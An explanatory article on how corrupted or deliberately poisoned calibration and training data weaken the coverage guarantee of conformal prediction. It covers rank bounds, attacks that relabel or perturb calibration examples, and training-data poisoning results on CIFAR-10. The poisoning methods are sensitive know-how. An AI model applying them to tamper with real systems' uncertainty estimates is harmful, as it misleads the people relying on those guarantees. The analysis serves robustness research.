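# Poisoned and corrupted calibration data in conformal prediction

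## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and what do the calibration data do?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's prediction into a set of candidate answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses in advance. For example, a classifier that would otherwise answer "fox" might answer "fox or cat", with the sets built to contain the right label 90% of the time. The method works with any model, however poor, and requires no assumption about the shape of the data distribution. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an early form in 1998. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the most widely used version today, in 2002.

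Split conformal prediction depends on a single threshold, which the user computes from the calibration data, a fairly small batch of labelled examples not used in training. If somebody tampers with these examples, or if they contain mistakes, the threshold shifts and the 90% coverage guarantee may no longer hold.

### From scores to a prediction set

The user trains a model on one set of labelled data and keeps a separate set of n examples for calibration. A score then measures how badly a label fits an input, according to the trained model, so a high score means a bad fit. For classification, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, begin with one of the simplest scores, which is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label. (Neural networks usually produce these probabilities with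 a softmax function, which converts raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one.) If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03, and if it gives the true label a probability of 0.12, the score is 0.88.

The user scores every calibration example with its own label and sorts the n scores from low to high. The threshold is the m-th smallest, where

m = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

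Here α is the miscoverage level, the share of cases in which the set may miss the true label, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the user scores every possible label and keeps those that score no higher than the threshold.

Take nine calibration photographs of animals and α = 0.2, so that m = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.03, 0.07, 0.10, 0.16, 0.22, 0.34, 0.48, 0.65 and 0.88. The eighth is 0.65, and that is the threshold. A new photograph arrives and the model is undecided:

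| Label | Model's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| fox | 0.36 | 0.64 | yes |
| dog | 0.11 | 0.89 | no |
| rabbit | 0.03 | 0.97 | no |

The prediction set is {cat, fox}. If the model had given "cat" 0.96, the set would have been {cat} alone. If it had given all four labels 0.25, every score would have been 0.75 and the set would have been empty, which counts as a miss. In regression, where the answer is a number, a common score is the distance between the model's prediction and the candidate value. The set is then an interval from the prediction minus the threshold to the prediction plus the threshold.

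A more realistic size, used from here on, is n = 1000 with α = 0.1. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 900.9 and m = 901, so the threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1000 scores and 99 scores lie above it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an equivalent description that makes the role of the calibration data plainer. The threshold is the smallest one at which the sets miss no more than a share α − (1−α)/n of the calibration examples, which here is 0.0991, or 99 examples out of 1000. Calibration is in effect a trial run that counts the misses at each possible threshold, so the count is wrong if some of the examples are wrong.

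### Why coverage holds

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. The coverage guarantee assumes only that the n calibration examples and the new test case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are records that a hospital picks at random, without replacement, from one archive, although those draws are not independent.

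The proof is short. The true label of the test case has some score S. The user doesn't know which label is the true one, but since the procedure tries every label, it tries that one too, and the true label enters the set exactly when S is at or below the threshold. Suppose no two scores are equal. Then S is at or below the m-th smallest calibration score when at most m−1 calibration scores lie below it, which is the same as S having rank m or lower among all n+1 scores. Exchangeability makes each of the n+1 ranks equally likely for S. Therefore

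coverage = m/(n+1).

Since m is at least (n+1)(1−α), coverage is at least 1−α, and rounding adds less than 1/(n+1). Coverage is 8/10 in the toy example and 901/1001, or 90.01%, in the running example.

The proof also explains why m is calculated from n+1 rather than n. With 1,000 calibration examples, using the 900th smallest score as the threshold would give coverage of 900/1001, or 89.91%, just under the 90% target. With very few calibration examples, m can exceed n, as it does at α = 0.1 for any n below 9. The threshold is then infinite by convention, so the prediction set contains every label. Ties between scores can only raise coverage, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the excess over m/(n+1) is at most the probability that the test score ties with some calibration score.

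This argument holds however good or bad the model is, and the training data need not resemble the calibration data. The calibration and test examples only need to be exchangeable given the training data, as they are, for instance, when someone else trained the model on unrelated data. The argument would fail if the model had been trained on the calibration examples, because their scores would be too low compared with the score of a new example.

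### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over both the test case and the draw of the calibration data. A user has only one calibration set, and its threshold may give coverage above or below 90%. If the draws are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage that a given calibration set delivers over all future cases follows a Beta(m, n+1−m) distribution. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this result. In the running example, the distribution has a mean of 0.9001 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. Angelopoulos and Bates describe coverage as typically between 0.88 and 0.92 at n = 1000, and recommend roughly that many calibration points for most purposes. This spread is useful for judging the damage from corruption. A loss of half a percentage point of coverage is smaller than the ordinary variation between calibration sets, while a loss of five points is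 far outside it.

The guarantee also does not apply to each input separately. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, with prediction sets that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B. Average coverage is still 90%. When inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, in regression, any method with that property under every data distribution must return intervals of infinite expected length. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews earlier impossibility results of the same kind. If inputs fall into a few known groups, the user can get coverage within each group by computing a separate threshold for each. Each threshold then depends on fewer calibration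 examples, so a few bad ones have more influence on it.

Conformal prediction does not guarantee small sets. A method that always returned every label would have perfect coverage, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes, and one that returned every label 90% of the time and nothing otherwise would have exactly 90% coverage. If the scores are pure noise, conformal prediction returns a random selection of labels large enough to reach the target coverage. The size of the sets depends on the model and the score, while coverage depends on exchangeability.

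### Where corruption can enter

That division largely determines what happens when someone alters data at different stages. An attacker who poisons the training data can ruin the model and make the prediction sets larger, but coverage still holds as long as the calibration and test data are clean. An attacker who alters test inputs leaves the threshold correct but makes the new case unlike the calibration cases used to set it. An attacker who alters the calibration data makes the threshold wrong for genuine test cases.

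If corruption makes the calibration scores too low, the threshold falls, the prediction sets shrink and coverage drops below 1−α. The only visible sign may be that the sets look more precise. If the corrupted scores are too high, the threshold rises and coverage stays at or above 1−α, but the sets include more wrong labels. Most of the literature treats the first case as the more serious attack, which is reasonable because it breaks the coverage guarantee.

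Exchangeability can also fail with nobody interfering. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ran standard conformal prediction on Australian electricity data whose distribution drifts over time, and coverage stayed far below the 90% target for a substantial stretch. They also derived a general limit on the loss. For the standard method,

loss of coverage ≤ (1/(n+1)) × Σ d(Z, Zⁱ), summed over i = 1, …, n,

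where Z is the whole sequence of calibration examples and test case, Zⁱ is that sequence after the test case and the i-th calibration example trade places, and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Under exchangeability every term is zero. The bound covers drift and tampering alike, but to get a number out of it one must know how far the bad examples are from the good, and a user with a corrupted calibration set usually doesn't. More specific assumptions about the corruption give more usable answers, and three of them recur.

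The harshest corruption model is an attacker who can alter a limited number of calibration examples. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) allows changes to at most k of the n examples. In label poisoning, the attacker can replace those k labels with any others. In feature poisoning, the labels stay the same, but the attacker can shift each of the k inputs by a limited amount, measured by distance for continuous data such as images and by the number of flipped bits for binary data. The analysis takes the worst case within these limits, which amounts to assuming that the attacker sees the data and the model and picks the most damaging changes. The largest effect of k such changes can be found by counting ranks.

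Random contamination is milder. In the version named after the statistician Peter Huber, each calibration example independently has probability ε of coming from some unknown other distribution. With n = 1000 and ε = 0.05, the expected number of bad examples is 50, with a standard deviation of about seven. The other distribution can be arbitrary, but the examples to be replaced are picked at random, so those near the threshold cannot be singled out.

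In random label noise, a common kind of corruption, the inputs are genuine but some labels are wrong by chance, as when a tired annotator marks a fox as a cat. If every example has the same chance of a wrong label, this is a special case of Huber contamination in which the contaminating distribution consists of real inputs with wrong labels. This structure matters because a wrong label on a real input usually gets a high score, and high scores push the threshold up.

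Annotators, suppliers of public datasets and users could all corrupt calibration data. A careless annotator produces label noise, and a dishonest one can poison as many labels as they are assigned. Dataset suppliers can alter any number of inputs and labels, and they can reach both the training and calibration data if both come from the same download. Users can corrupt calibration data when a company reuses their feedback for calibration. Each user controls only a few examples, though one person with many accounts controls more. Few of these people would see the whole calibration set or the model's scores, so it is pessimistic to assume an attacker who sees everything. The assumption is still useful, because a threshold that is safe against that attacker is safe against any weaker attacker who can corrupt the same number of examples. Attackers need fewer examples when the calibration set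 is small, since ten examples are 0.001% of a million training images but 1% of a thousand calibration points.

The usual test of a conformal procedure won't catch any of this. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeatedly splitting a pool of held-out examples at random into calibration and validation parts, and checking that average coverage is near 1−α. Random splitting makes the two parts exchangeable whatever the pool contains, and the test measures coverage of the recorded labels rather than the true ones. If the corruption happened before the split, the average will therefore be m/(n+1), or 90.01% in the running example, even when a third of the labels are wrong. A separate validation set with trustworthy labels would reveal any gap between this figure and coverage of the true labels, but anyone who had a large enough one could calibrate on it instead. Without one, the size of the corruption,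 k or ε, has to be judged from outside the data, by considering who handled the examples and how many they could have changed.

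## How far can a few altered points move the threshold?

An attacker who alters k calibration examples can move the threshold by at most k places in the sorted list of clean scores. With 1000 calibration examples and a 90% target, ten altered examples can lower coverage by about one percentage point, and fifty can lower it by about five. This limit holds for any model and any score, and the proof only requires counting.

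### An attacker who sees the data first

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly bad data, has a standard worst-case adversary. The adversary sees a clean sample of n points and replaces up to a fixed share ε of them with any values, without marking the replacements. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) lets the altered sample differ from the clean one in at most εn places. For calibration data, the points are the n scores and εn is the poisoning budget k.

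By contrast, *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) assumes that each observation is corrupted independently of the others. The limit below allows altered points to have any score, so it also covers real attackers, who may not be able to produce every score they want by changing labels or inputs.

### The rank bound

Let s(1) ≤ s(2) ≤ … ≤ s(n) be the clean calibration scores in order, so that the clean threshold is s(m). The attacker replaces at most k of them, and the user takes the m-th smallest score in the altered list. Call this new threshold T. Then

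s(m−k) ≤ T ≤ s(m+k),

where s(j) means −∞ if j is below 1 and +∞ if j is above n.

For the lower end, at least n−m+k+1 clean scores are at or above s(m−k). The attacker has changed at most k of them, so at least n−m+1 remain in the altered list. That leaves at most m−1 scores below s(m−k), so the m-th smallest score in the altered list is at least s(m−k). For the upper end, at least m+k clean scores are at or below s(m+k). At least m of these remain after the attack, so the m-th smallest score in the altered list is at most s(m+k).

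To get from ranks to coverage, let S be the score of the test case's true label, which the attacker does not touch. Whenever S is at or below s(m−k), it is also at or below T, whatever the attacker did, and the prediction set contains the true label. S is exchangeable with the clean scores, so the argument that gave m/(n+1) for clean data applies at rank m−k:

coverage ≥ (m−k)/(n+1).

If the scores have no ties, an attacker who pushes T down to s(m−k) brings coverage to exactly this value. Ties can only raise coverage. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026), a paper about language models that answer from documents held by many parties, proves the step from rank to probability for any rank, with ties allowed.

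The floor holds even if the attacker sees the test case in advance, because the inequality between T and s(m−k) is true for every possible sample. But the proof assumes the model is fixed. It would fail if an attacker could retrain the model to suit the calibration data, because S and the clean scores would no longer be exchangeable.

Zargarbashi and colleagues measure the harm of a poisoned threshold by finding its rank among the clean scores and computing the new coverage from that rank. The bound of Barber and colleagues, which adds up distances between distributions, also gives a coverage loss of at most k/(n+1) when the data are independent and k of the calibration points come from other distributions. This requires the positions of the k points to be fixed before the data are drawn, a condition the rank argument doesn't need. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*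 (2024) uses a related result, credited to Lu and colleagues (2023), that converts an error in the threshold's rank into an error in coverage when many separate clients hold the calibration data.

### Lowering the threshold

An attacker can reach the lower end by giving the k highest-scoring examples new scores at or below s(m−k). Each change moves one score from above the new threshold to at or below it, so the m-th smallest score moves down the clean list by one place.

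In the example with nine animal photographs, the threshold was the eighth smallest score, 0.65. Suppose an attacker changes the ninth score from 0.88 to 0.02. The threshold drops to 0.48, which was the seventh smallest score in the clean list. The new photograph, which scored 0.50 for "cat" and 0.64 for "fox", now gets an empty set instead of {cat, fox}. Over all future photographs, coverage drops from 8/10 to 7/10.

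Lowering a score that was already at or below s(m−k) does not move the threshold, and with a 90% target most scores are already that low. Random contamination therefore reduces coverage much less than an attack that chooses which points to alter.

The table gives the lowest coverage an attacker can cause at a 90% target, for calibration sets of different sizes. The last column gives the number of points an attacker needs to alter to raise the threshold without limit.

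| Calibration examples n | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 | Points needed for an unlimited threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.902 | 0.804 | 0.706 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.851 | 0.802 | 0.406 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.850 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.895 | 1,000 |

Each altered point can lower coverage by up to 1/(n+1), so the possible loss depends on the ratio of altered points to calibration points. Keeping the loss under one percentage point requires about a hundred calibration points for every altered one. A larger calibration set helps only if the number of altered points grows more slowly than the set. For example, collecting more data limits the harm from a person who controls ten records, but not from a labelling firm that always handles 5% of the data.

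In a simulated regression task in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022), adversarial changes to 7% of the calibration responses lowered coverage from the 90% target to about 83%, very close to what this arithmetic gives.

A small attack is also hard to tell from the ordinary variation between calibration sets. Ten alterations to a set of 1000 bring average coverage down to 89%, but about one clean set in seven gives coverage below that when the draws are independent. Fifty alterations bring the average down to 85%, and under the same assumption fewer than one clean set in 100,000 gives coverage that low.

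A stricter target makes the same attack more serious. At α = 0.01 and n = 1000, m is 991, and ten altered points lower coverage from 99% to 98%. The drop is again one percentage point, but it doubles how often the sets miss the true label. Barber and colleagues give the same caveat about their own bound, which also adds a fixed amount to the error rate. When the allowed error is very small, that amount can be a large relative increase.

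### Raising the threshold

An attacker may instead want to make the prediction sets too large to be useful. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) defines prediction sets as "coverage reliable" if an attacker cannot remove labels from them and "size reliable" if an attacker cannot add labels.

An attacker can raise the threshold from s(m) to s(m+k) by giving very high scores to k low-scoring examples. With n = 1000, altering 50 points moves the threshold from rank 901 to rank 951, and coverage rises to 95%. With 99 altered points, the threshold is the largest clean score. With 100, only 900 clean scores remain, so the 901st smallest score is one of the attacker's, and the attacker can make the threshold arbitrarily high. In general, the attacker needs n−m+1 points to do this, which equals α(n+1) rounded down. In regression, the interval can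 then be arbitrarily long. In classification, if the score is one minus the model's probability, setting the altered scores to the maximum of 1 makes every prediction set contain every label.

How much the sets grow before that point depends on the spacing of the clean scores. Suppose a regression model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the score is the size of the error. The clean threshold is then about 1.64. Moving fifty points upward raises it to about 1.96, which makes the intervals 19% longer, while moving fifty downward lowers it to about 1.44 and makes them 12% shorter. Each further point moved upward tends to raise the threshold by more, because large errors are rare and the gaps between neighbouring scores are wider. With ninety-nine altered points the threshold is typically about 3.3, double the clean one, and with one more it has no upper limit.

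*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) proves a large-sample version of this, in which chance decides which points are bad but the bad points can take any value. The threshold can rise without limit exactly when the bad share reaches α. It can fall only by a bounded amount, because an interval can't have negative length. In the paper's simulation, with 5,000 calibration points, a 90% target and planted responses of −80, the error in interval length rose sharply as the planted share approached 10%. Genuine responses in that simulation lie within a few units of zero.

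An attacker who wants to raise the threshold hardly needs to choose which points to alter, since about nine in ten scores are below it. The attack can therefore succeed without knowledge of the model, as long as the planted examples look wrong enough to get high scores.

For a 90% target, an attacker needs to control a tenth of the calibration data to raise the threshold until the prediction sets contain every label, and nine tenths to lower it until coverage is zero. Lowering the threshold can still be as serious a threat, because sets that miss the truth 15% of the time instead of 10% are harder to notice than sets that contain every label.

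### Why the number of outliers matters and their size does not

Suppose a model predicts house prices with an average error of $20,000 on 1000 calibration houses. If someone enters a $300,000 house as $300 million, the average error jumps to about $320,000, but the conformal threshold moves at most from the 901st smallest of the original errors to the 902nd. It would move by the same amount if the typo had added only one zero, as long as the resulting error was still larger than the 902nd.

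The threshold depends on how many scores lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) uses this as a lemma: a quantile doesn't change when the values above it are replaced by other values above it. Zhang and colleagues show that, under contamination, making the bad scores larger does no further harm once they exceed the highest threshold they can produce. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), which studies a calibration set with a fixed number of outliers, bounds the error rate using the share of outlier scores at or below a given value (their empirical distribution function).

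Robust statistics uses the same idea to protect the mean from altered points. The trimmed mean discards the k smallest and k largest values and averages the rest. In their proof for contaminated samples, Oliveira and colleagues compare the trimmed mean of the altered sample with a mean of the clean sample that trims different numbers of points at the two ends. The altered points shift the trimming by a few ranks, as they do the conformal threshold. The amount of trimming they recommend includes the number of altered points, so the user has to know ε or a limit on it.

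Corruption that can change any number of scores, but each only slightly, needs a different measure. If no score moves by more than ρ, no order statistic does either, and the RAG paper uses this fact to correct its threshold. But a small ρ does not limit lost coverage in general, because many genuine scores may lie so close to the threshold that a small shift in the threshold moves it past all of them.

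### Adding and deleting examples

Altering a score amounts to deleting it and adding another, and the deletion and the addition do different amounts of harm. Deletion also changes the threshold's rank m, because the user computes m from the number of remaining examples.

Deleting the 50 highest of 1000 scores leaves n = 950 and m = 856. The threshold is then the 856th smallest clean score, and coverage falls to 856/1001, or 85.5%, almost as low as the 85.0% that altering 50 scores can cause. Adding 50 very low scores instead gives n = 1050 and m = 946. Because 50 of the scores below the threshold are fake, the threshold is the 896th smallest clean score, and coverage is 89.5%. With a 90% target, each deleted high score lowers the threshold by about 0.9 of a rank, and each added low score lowers it by about 0.1.

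People who can only add new examples, such as customers whose feedback a company reuses, can therefore do little to reduce coverage. They can inflate the prediction sets much more easily. Adding 50 very high scores to the same data raises the threshold to the 946th clean score, and adding 111 lets the attacker raise it as high as they like.

Deletion can cause harm without an attacker. An analyst who removes the 50 worst-fitting calibration examples as "obvious outliers" causes the same loss of 4.5 points if those examples were genuine. Removing outliers often helps when estimating a mean, but when setting a conformal threshold it discards evidence of how wrong the model can be.

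### Separate thresholds for classes or groups

When each class has its own threshold, as in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023), a label enters the prediction set if its score is no higher than the threshold for that class. The rank bound then applies to each class separately, with n replaced by the number of examples in that class.

Suppose there are 20 equally common classes with 50 calibration examples each. Within a class m is 46, and clean coverage is 46/51, or 90.2%. Each altered example can lower that class's coverage by 1/51, about two percentage points, so five alterations in one class can lower its coverage to 41/51, or 80.4%. The average over all 20 classes falls only from 90.2% to 89.7%, which is unlikely to look suspicious. With one threshold for all 1000 examples, five alterations could also lower average coverage by about half a point. Separate thresholds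 therefore leave the total damage about the same but let the attacker choose which classes lose coverage.

Five alterations in the opposite direction make that class's threshold infinite. If the class is "rabbit", every prediction set then includes "rabbit", whatever the photograph shows. In classes with 9 to 18 calibration examples, one altered example is enough to do this.

Changing one label can move two thresholds in opposite directions, because the recorded label decides which class an example counts towards. If someone relabels one of the highest-scoring rabbit photographs as a dog, the rabbit class in the example above is left with 49 examples and its threshold moves down to clean rank 45, so coverage for rabbits falls to 45/51, or 88.2%. If the photograph looks nothing like a dog either, the dog class gains a high score, its threshold rises by one rank, and "dog" appears in more sets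 than it should.

Groups defined by something other than the label, such as hospitals or age bands, work the same way, except that changing an example's label doesn't move it to another group. To make an example count toward a different group's threshold, an attacker has to change its recorded group.

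## Which changes to labels or inputs lower coverage, and what did experiments find?

The rank bound covers attackers who can give an altered example any score. A real attacker changes a label or an input, and the model then produces the score. To lower the threshold, the attacker has to alter an example that the model predicts badly so that it scores like one the model predicts well, which is possible for only some examples.

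### Relabelling hides the model's mistakes

Suppose a calibration photograph shows a fox, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.80 and "fox" 0.12. If the score is one minus the probability, the recorded label "fox" scores 0.88. An attacker who changes the label to "cat" lowers the score to 0.20. Calibration counts how often the prediction sets would leave out the recorded label, and this photograph no longer adds to that count.

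The label the model predicts has the lowest score, so switching to that label does the most to lower the threshold. If the model already predicts the recorded label, changing it cannot help the attacker, because every other label scores at least as high. The attacker can therefore use only the examples the model misclassifies, and a more accurate model misclassifies fewer.

In the running example of 1000 calibration examples and a 90% target, 99 scores lie above the threshold. If the model is right on 95% of the calibration examples, an attacker who changes every label can lower only the scores of the 50 examples the model gets wrong. The threshold then stays at or above the 851st smallest clean score, and coverage stays at or above 85.0%. If the model is right on 99%, coverage can't fall below 89.0%. On clean data a more accurate model makes the sets smaller without changing coverage, but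 under label poisoning it also limits how far coverage can fall.

An attacker gains more by relabelling points that the model misclassifies with high confidence than with low confidence. If the model's most likely label has a probability of only 0.35, relabelling can lower the score only to 0.65, which may still be above the threshold the attacker is aiming for.

The same limit holds for adaptive prediction sets (APS), the score that Zargarbashi and colleagues mainly use in their experiments. A label's APS score is the total probability of all the labels the model ranks above it, plus a random fraction of its own probability. The model's top-ranked label has no labels above it, so it has the lowest score for any given random fraction.

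To choose the labels, the attacker needs only the model's predictions on the examples they control, not its parameters. A stand-in model would also work, as long as it makes similar mistakes.

Coverage can fall in the same way without an attacker. If a labelling tool shows annotators the model's suggestion, busy annotators may accept it without looking closely, and each mistake they accept lowers a score. If they accept 30 confident mistakes from among the 99 examples above the threshold, coverage in the running example can drop to about 87%, and the model will agree with the calibration labels unusually often. Random labelling mistakes mostly raise scores instead.

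### Changing an input within a small ball

In feature poisoning, the attacker slightly changes a calibration input, such as an image, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the correct label. Ordinary adversarial examples, by contrast, are test images changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Because the label of a poisoned image is still correct, a person who compared the image with its label would not see anything wrong.

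For images, Zargarbashi and colleagues limit the change to at most a fixed Euclidean distance from the original, about 0.12 in their main examples. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image moves each number by about 0.002, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

They search this ball with projected gradient descent. The attacker computes which small change to the pixels would lower the score fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves the image back to the edge if it has left the ball, and repeats, for 40 steps in total. This kind of attack may not find the lowest score in the ball, so it can understate how far the score can be lowered.

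Changing the input works on examples where relabelling doesn't help, such as a photograph that the model classifies correctly but with little confidence. However, a barely visible change to the pixels may move a score only a little, while a label change can take it from 0.88 to 0.20. The models in these experiments also average their scores over 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which makes the scores change slowly as the image changes.

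Papers count these changes differently, so the same budget can allow different attacks. Zargarbashi and colleagues count each altered example as one unit of k, whether the attacker changed its label or its features. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* counts a flipped label as one change and an altered input as two, a deletion and an insertion, with no limit on how much the input is altered. A budget of ten in that paper covers ten flipped labels or five replaced images. An attacker who can replace an image can pick one that the model classifies easily, and then little except the rank bound limits the damage.

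### The lowest threshold within reach

Both kinds of change fit one formula. Let lo_i be the lowest score the attacker can give to example i. For relabelling it is the score of the model's preferred label, and for input changes it is the lowest score of the correct label anywhere in the ball. It is never above the clean score, since the attacker can leave the example alone. If the attacker alters at most k examples, the lowest threshold they can produce is

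max( s(m−k), lo(m) ),

where s(m−k) is the clean score of rank m−k, as before, and lo(m) is the m-th smallest of the values lo_1, …, lo_n.

To prove this, let t be any value. The threshold is at or below t exactly when at least m of the scores after the attack are at or below t. Let A be the number of clean scores at or below t, and B the number of examples whose lo_i is at or below t. Altering k examples can raise the count from A to at most A + k, and the count can't exceed B because no other example's score can be lowered to t. The highest count the attacker can reach is therefore the smaller of A + k and B. This is at least m when A ≥ m−k and B ≥ m, which means t is at least s(m−k) and at least lo(m). The lowest threshold the attacker can reach is therefore the larger of s(m−k) and lo(m).

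For example, with four calibration photographs and α = 0.4, m is ⌈5 × 0.6⌉ = 3, so the clean threshold is the third smallest score.

| Photograph | Probability of true label | Model's preferred label | Clean score | Lowest score by relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, 0.90 | cat, 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | dog, 0.70 | dog, 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | fox, 0.40 | dog, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
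| 4 | cat, 0.20 | fox, 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The clean threshold is 0.60. For one changed label, s(m−k) is the second smallest clean score, 0.30, and the third smallest value in the last column is 0.45, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.45. Trying the options by hand gives the same answer. Relabelling photograph 3 as a dog produces the scores 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80, and the third smallest, 0.45, becomes the threshold. Relabelling photograph 4 as a fox instead lowers the threshold only to 0.50. Changing both labels still gives 0.45, although the rank bound would have allowed 0.10.

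Suppose the model had made its mistake on photograph 4 with more confidence, giving "fox" 0.75. The lowest score for that photograph would be 0.25, and the third smallest value in the last column would be 0.30. One change would then lower the threshold to 0.30, the lowest value the rank bound permits.

The proof also shows that the examples worth altering are those whose clean score is above the new threshold and whose lo_i is at or below it. If the attacker can assign any score, the highest-scoring examples work as well as any others. If each score can move only a little, the highest scores cannot be lowered to the threshold, so the useful examples are those just above it.

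In the running example, suppose the clean threshold is 0.80, the scores just below it are 0.002 apart, and an attacker can lower an input's score by at most 0.05 by altering the input. Altering ten well-chosen inputs lowers the threshold by ten places to 0.78 and coverage to 89.0%. Altering 25 lowers the threshold to 0.75 and coverage to 87.5%. Altering more, even all 1000, has no further effect because lo(m) is also 0.75. The same limit applies to accidents that look harmless, such as when an engineer sharpens every calibration photograph but forgets to sharpen the ones that arrive later.

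Similarly, if hi_i is the highest score the attacker can give to example i, the highest threshold the attacker can reach is the smaller of s(m+k) and the m-th smallest hi_i. When the attacker relabels examples, the second value rarely limits the threshold much, because nearly every photograph has some label to which the model assigns a very low probability, and that label gives it a score close to the maximum. Unlike lowering the threshold, raising it by relabelling therefore does not require the model to make mistakes.

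### Flipped labels and altered images on CIFAR-10

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested both attacks on ordinary split conformal prediction. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet-110 image classifier that other researchers had trained on noisy images. They describe a setup with 900 test photographs and calibration sets of 100 to 150 examples, which they consider more realistic than sets of 1000. They averaged the results over 100 random draws of calibration data.

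The paper reports coverage with zero, one and two label flips. The last two columns of the table show the lowest coverage that the rank bound allows at a 90% target. The paper's target also appears to be 90%, based on its coverage without flips.

| Flipped labels | Reported coverage | Lowest possible with 100 calibration examples | Lowest possible with 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
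| 1 | 0.872 | 0.891 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.859 | 0.881 | 0.887 |

Chance could explain the difference between the reported coverage without flips and 0.901, but the figures for one and two flips are lower than they should be. One flip can lower coverage by at most 1/101, or about one percentage point, with 100 calibration examples, and by at most 0.7 points with 150. The reported drop is 2.5 points for the first flip and a further 1.3 points for the second, both more than the bound.

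Random variation is an unlikely cause of the gap. The comparison uses the same kind of calibration draw before and after the flip, and if the 100 draws were independent, the average loss would typically differ from its expected value by only about a tenth of a point. The paper's rule for finding the threshold doesn't explain the gap either. Its optimisation program puts αn scores, rounded down, beyond the threshold, while the standard rule uses α(n+1), rounded down, but both give the same rank at 100 or 150 examples and α = 0.1.

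One flip could lower coverage by 2.5 points only if the calibration set had about 40 examples or fewer, and the paper mentions none that small. The only other size it gives, in a timing comparison, is 204, where one flip should lower coverage by about half a point. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its general finding, that a few chosen labels can push coverage below the target when the calibration set is small, agrees with the counting argument. But until somebody reproduces the exact figures, the rank bound is a better guide to how much one or two flips can lower coverage.

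The attack on inputs first applies projected gradient descent to every calibration photograph to find how far each score can fall. An optimisation program with two binary variables per calibration example then chooses which k photographs to alter. A commercial solver takes up to a few minutes to run it. With the formula above, sorting two lists gives the same answer. The attacker computes the lowest achievable threshold, then picks the examples whose scores start above it and can be lowered to it.

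Zargarbashi and colleagues report that coverage falls slightly when the attacker can alter a limited number of photographs and significantly when the attacker can alter all of them. The formula predicts this pattern. When k is small, the threshold can move at most k places, however far the scores can fall. When k equals n, the rank limit disappears and the threshold drops to lo(m), so the damage depends only on the size of the ball and on how many genuine scores lie between lo(m) and the clean threshold. An attacker limited to faint changes therefore needs access to many photographs, while one who can relabel may need only a few.

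### Poisoning the training data leaves coverage intact

An attacker may be able to alter the training data but not the calibration data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, describe what they call the first poisoning attacks aimed at prediction sets. The attacker doesn't know the model's parameters or how its owner trains it, and can't alter the test data. But the attacker can add a limited number of altered examples to the training data, for instance by publishing them where developers collect images. The attacker also trains a substitute model on their own similar dataset.

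The attacker picks target examples and tries to shrink their prediction sets in the "overconfidence" version of the attack or enlarge them in the "underconfidence" version. To hide the attack, the attacker also tries to keep the model's predictions for the targets correct and the correct labels in their prediction sets.

Crafting the altered images is a two-level optimisation problem, because the attacker wants them to have the desired effect after someone else trains a model on them. Retraining a network after every small adjustment would take too long, so Li and colleagues estimate how the substitute model's parameters would shift if the altered images replaced the originals, and adjust the images until that shift is in the direction the attacker wants. They also optimise against a slightly disturbed version of the substitute model, chosen to be the worst case for the attacker, because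 the victim's training run will not end with exactly the same parameters.

The experiments set aside 10% of the data for calibration and aim for 90% coverage. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 2% of the training data shrank the target examples' prediction sets by 48%, from an average of 2.0 labels to just over one, when the score was one minus the model's probability. With RAPS, a variant of the APS score designed for smaller sets, the reduction was 54%, from about 2.84 labels to about 1.3. Adding random noise to the same share of images reduced the sets by less than 32%. Measured coverage stayed similar to that of the unpoisoned model.

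Three existing defences against training-data poisoning helped somewhat. With the simplest score and no defence, poisoning shrank the prediction sets by 46%. The reduction was 34% with training on the hardest of several randomly altered copies of each image, 39% with a form of adversarial training on poisoned images, and 38% with a method that looks for suspicious examples during training and drops them. A version of conformal prediction built to withstand altered test inputs gave no protection by itself, and its sets shrank by 49%.

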